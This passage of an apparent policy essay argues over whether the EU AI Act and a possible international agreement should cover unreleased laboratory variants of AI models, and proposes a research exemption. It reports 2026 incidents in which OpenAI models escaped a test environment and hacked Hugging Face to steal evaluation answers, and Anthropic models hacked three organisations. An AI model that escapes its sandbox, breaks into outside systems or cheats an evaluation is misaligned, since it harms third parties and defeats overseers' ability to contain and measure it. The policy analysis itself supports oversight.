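Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act probably does not cover testing before internal deployment. It would therefore not cover Variant A while evaluators were measuring the model's capabilities, but might cover it if engineers began to rely on it for daily work. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move gradually from experiment to routine use, with no single moment that counts as deployment.

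### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two sets of accidents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical dispute. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an evaluation, The Next Web reported. At the end of the month, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations.

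OpenAI said in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Andrš (2026) asks in light of this whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Andrš argues that companies can't assume that whatever they keep in-house is out of scope.

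In August, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Lawyers objected that the Act's research exclusion exempts testing.

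As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January and said the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

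If the Commission takes that view, it may be able to penalise a company without deciding that every laboratory copy needs a file. A fine could therefore leave it unclear whether anyone has to declare a variant that stays in the laboratory and causes no accident.

### Why an agreement could go further

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already cover internal use, but in little detail. Large developers must send officials confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Kwon and Casper note that the summaries need not include the underlying test data. Neither law requires a list of internal models, so officials could read a summary without learning that Variant A exists.

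Officials can only use powers to demand information on models they already know exist. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and weights, but it would have to request them.

States could agree that the duty to declare a variant begins when somebody makes or keeps it, whether or not anyone sells it, as under the US rules on dangerous germs. An agreement could also cover government laboratories, whereas the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

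Safety is a good reason to include laboratory copies, which can be more dangerous than the product. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use versions without refusals internally and may let them change code or start training runs, which outside customers couldn't do. Someone who stole Variant A would have no safeguards to remove. The 2026 breaches also show that a model can do damage outside a company while the company is still testing it.

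### An exemption for research variants

Most laboratory variants exist for good reasons, so an agreement would need a research exemption. The exemption can't depend only on the maker's stated purpose, because inspectors can't determine that purpose from the weights. EU chemicals law, which Pistillo uses to interpret the AI Act, adds conditions that inspectors can check. Under that law, work on a substance counts as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne a year.

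A limit on quantity doesn't carry over directly to models, since one stolen copy can become thousands. But an agreement could limit how much a variant runs. Answering a set of 16,000 test questions takes the invented parent model about 1.6×10^19 FLOP. If a company ran 1,000 copies of Variant B all day, each producing 50 tokens a second, they would use about 2.2×10^21 FLOP, or 135 times as much. A limit between those figures would separate many tests from routine work, but it would not prevent a one-off misuse, and long tests of AI agents would need a larger allowance.

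The exemption could say that a research variant needs no separate declaration as long as:

- a named institution keeps it at a named site without live internet access
- the institution records its parent, what changed, any hidden trigger and who has used it
- nobody uses it for products or other routine work
- it stays within the limit on running compute
- the institution deletes or declares it by a fixed date
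- the institution immediately reports any theft, leak or escape.

Publishing the weights would end the exemption.

Companies and governments could still abuse these terms. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who warn that firms could get around the AI Act by presenting their work as research and development. A company might also fine-tune its variant slightly before each deadline and call the result a new variant, so the deadline should run from the first variant in the series. A government could run a weapons programme and call it "defensive testing", since a military laboratory could meet most of the conditions. The exemption should therefore excuse researchers from filing a declaration but not from inspection.

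### The researchers' case against heavy reporting

Researchers have good reason to resist a much more demanding requirement. Hossain and colleagues' study of tampering involved up to 7,560 trials, most of which altered a model's weights. At ten minutes per entry, declaring every trial would take up to 1,260 hours. University groups rarely have the staff for this, and attackers wouldn't file entries, so the work would fall mainly on people trying to find weaknesses before attackers do.

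Delay could also make models less safe. If evaluators needed approval for every stripped copy, they would probably test fewer of them before a release, which would make the parent's file worse. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that badly drawn rules on internal models could discourage useful experiments.

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds a set level. It raised its draft level after finding that several models below the new one came from academic or non-profit groups that had trained them only for research. An agreement that covered only variants of declared models would similarly leave out much academic work, which often uses smaller models. Probably none of the parent models in Hossain and colleagues' tests took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

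One entry per project should usually be enough for research on declared models. The entry would name the parent model, the site and the kinds of change, and describe in detail only the variants the researchers keep. They could file it when the project starts, without waiting for approval.

The secure-site condition would still exclude many independent researchers, because they rent computers online. If the parent model is open-weight, an agreement could drop that condition for variants that differ from the parent only in lacking its safeguards. Securing a copy of Variant A does little good if anyone can download the parent and make another for about $16 of chip time. The condition should stay for variants like B, which have hacking skills that the public parent lacks.
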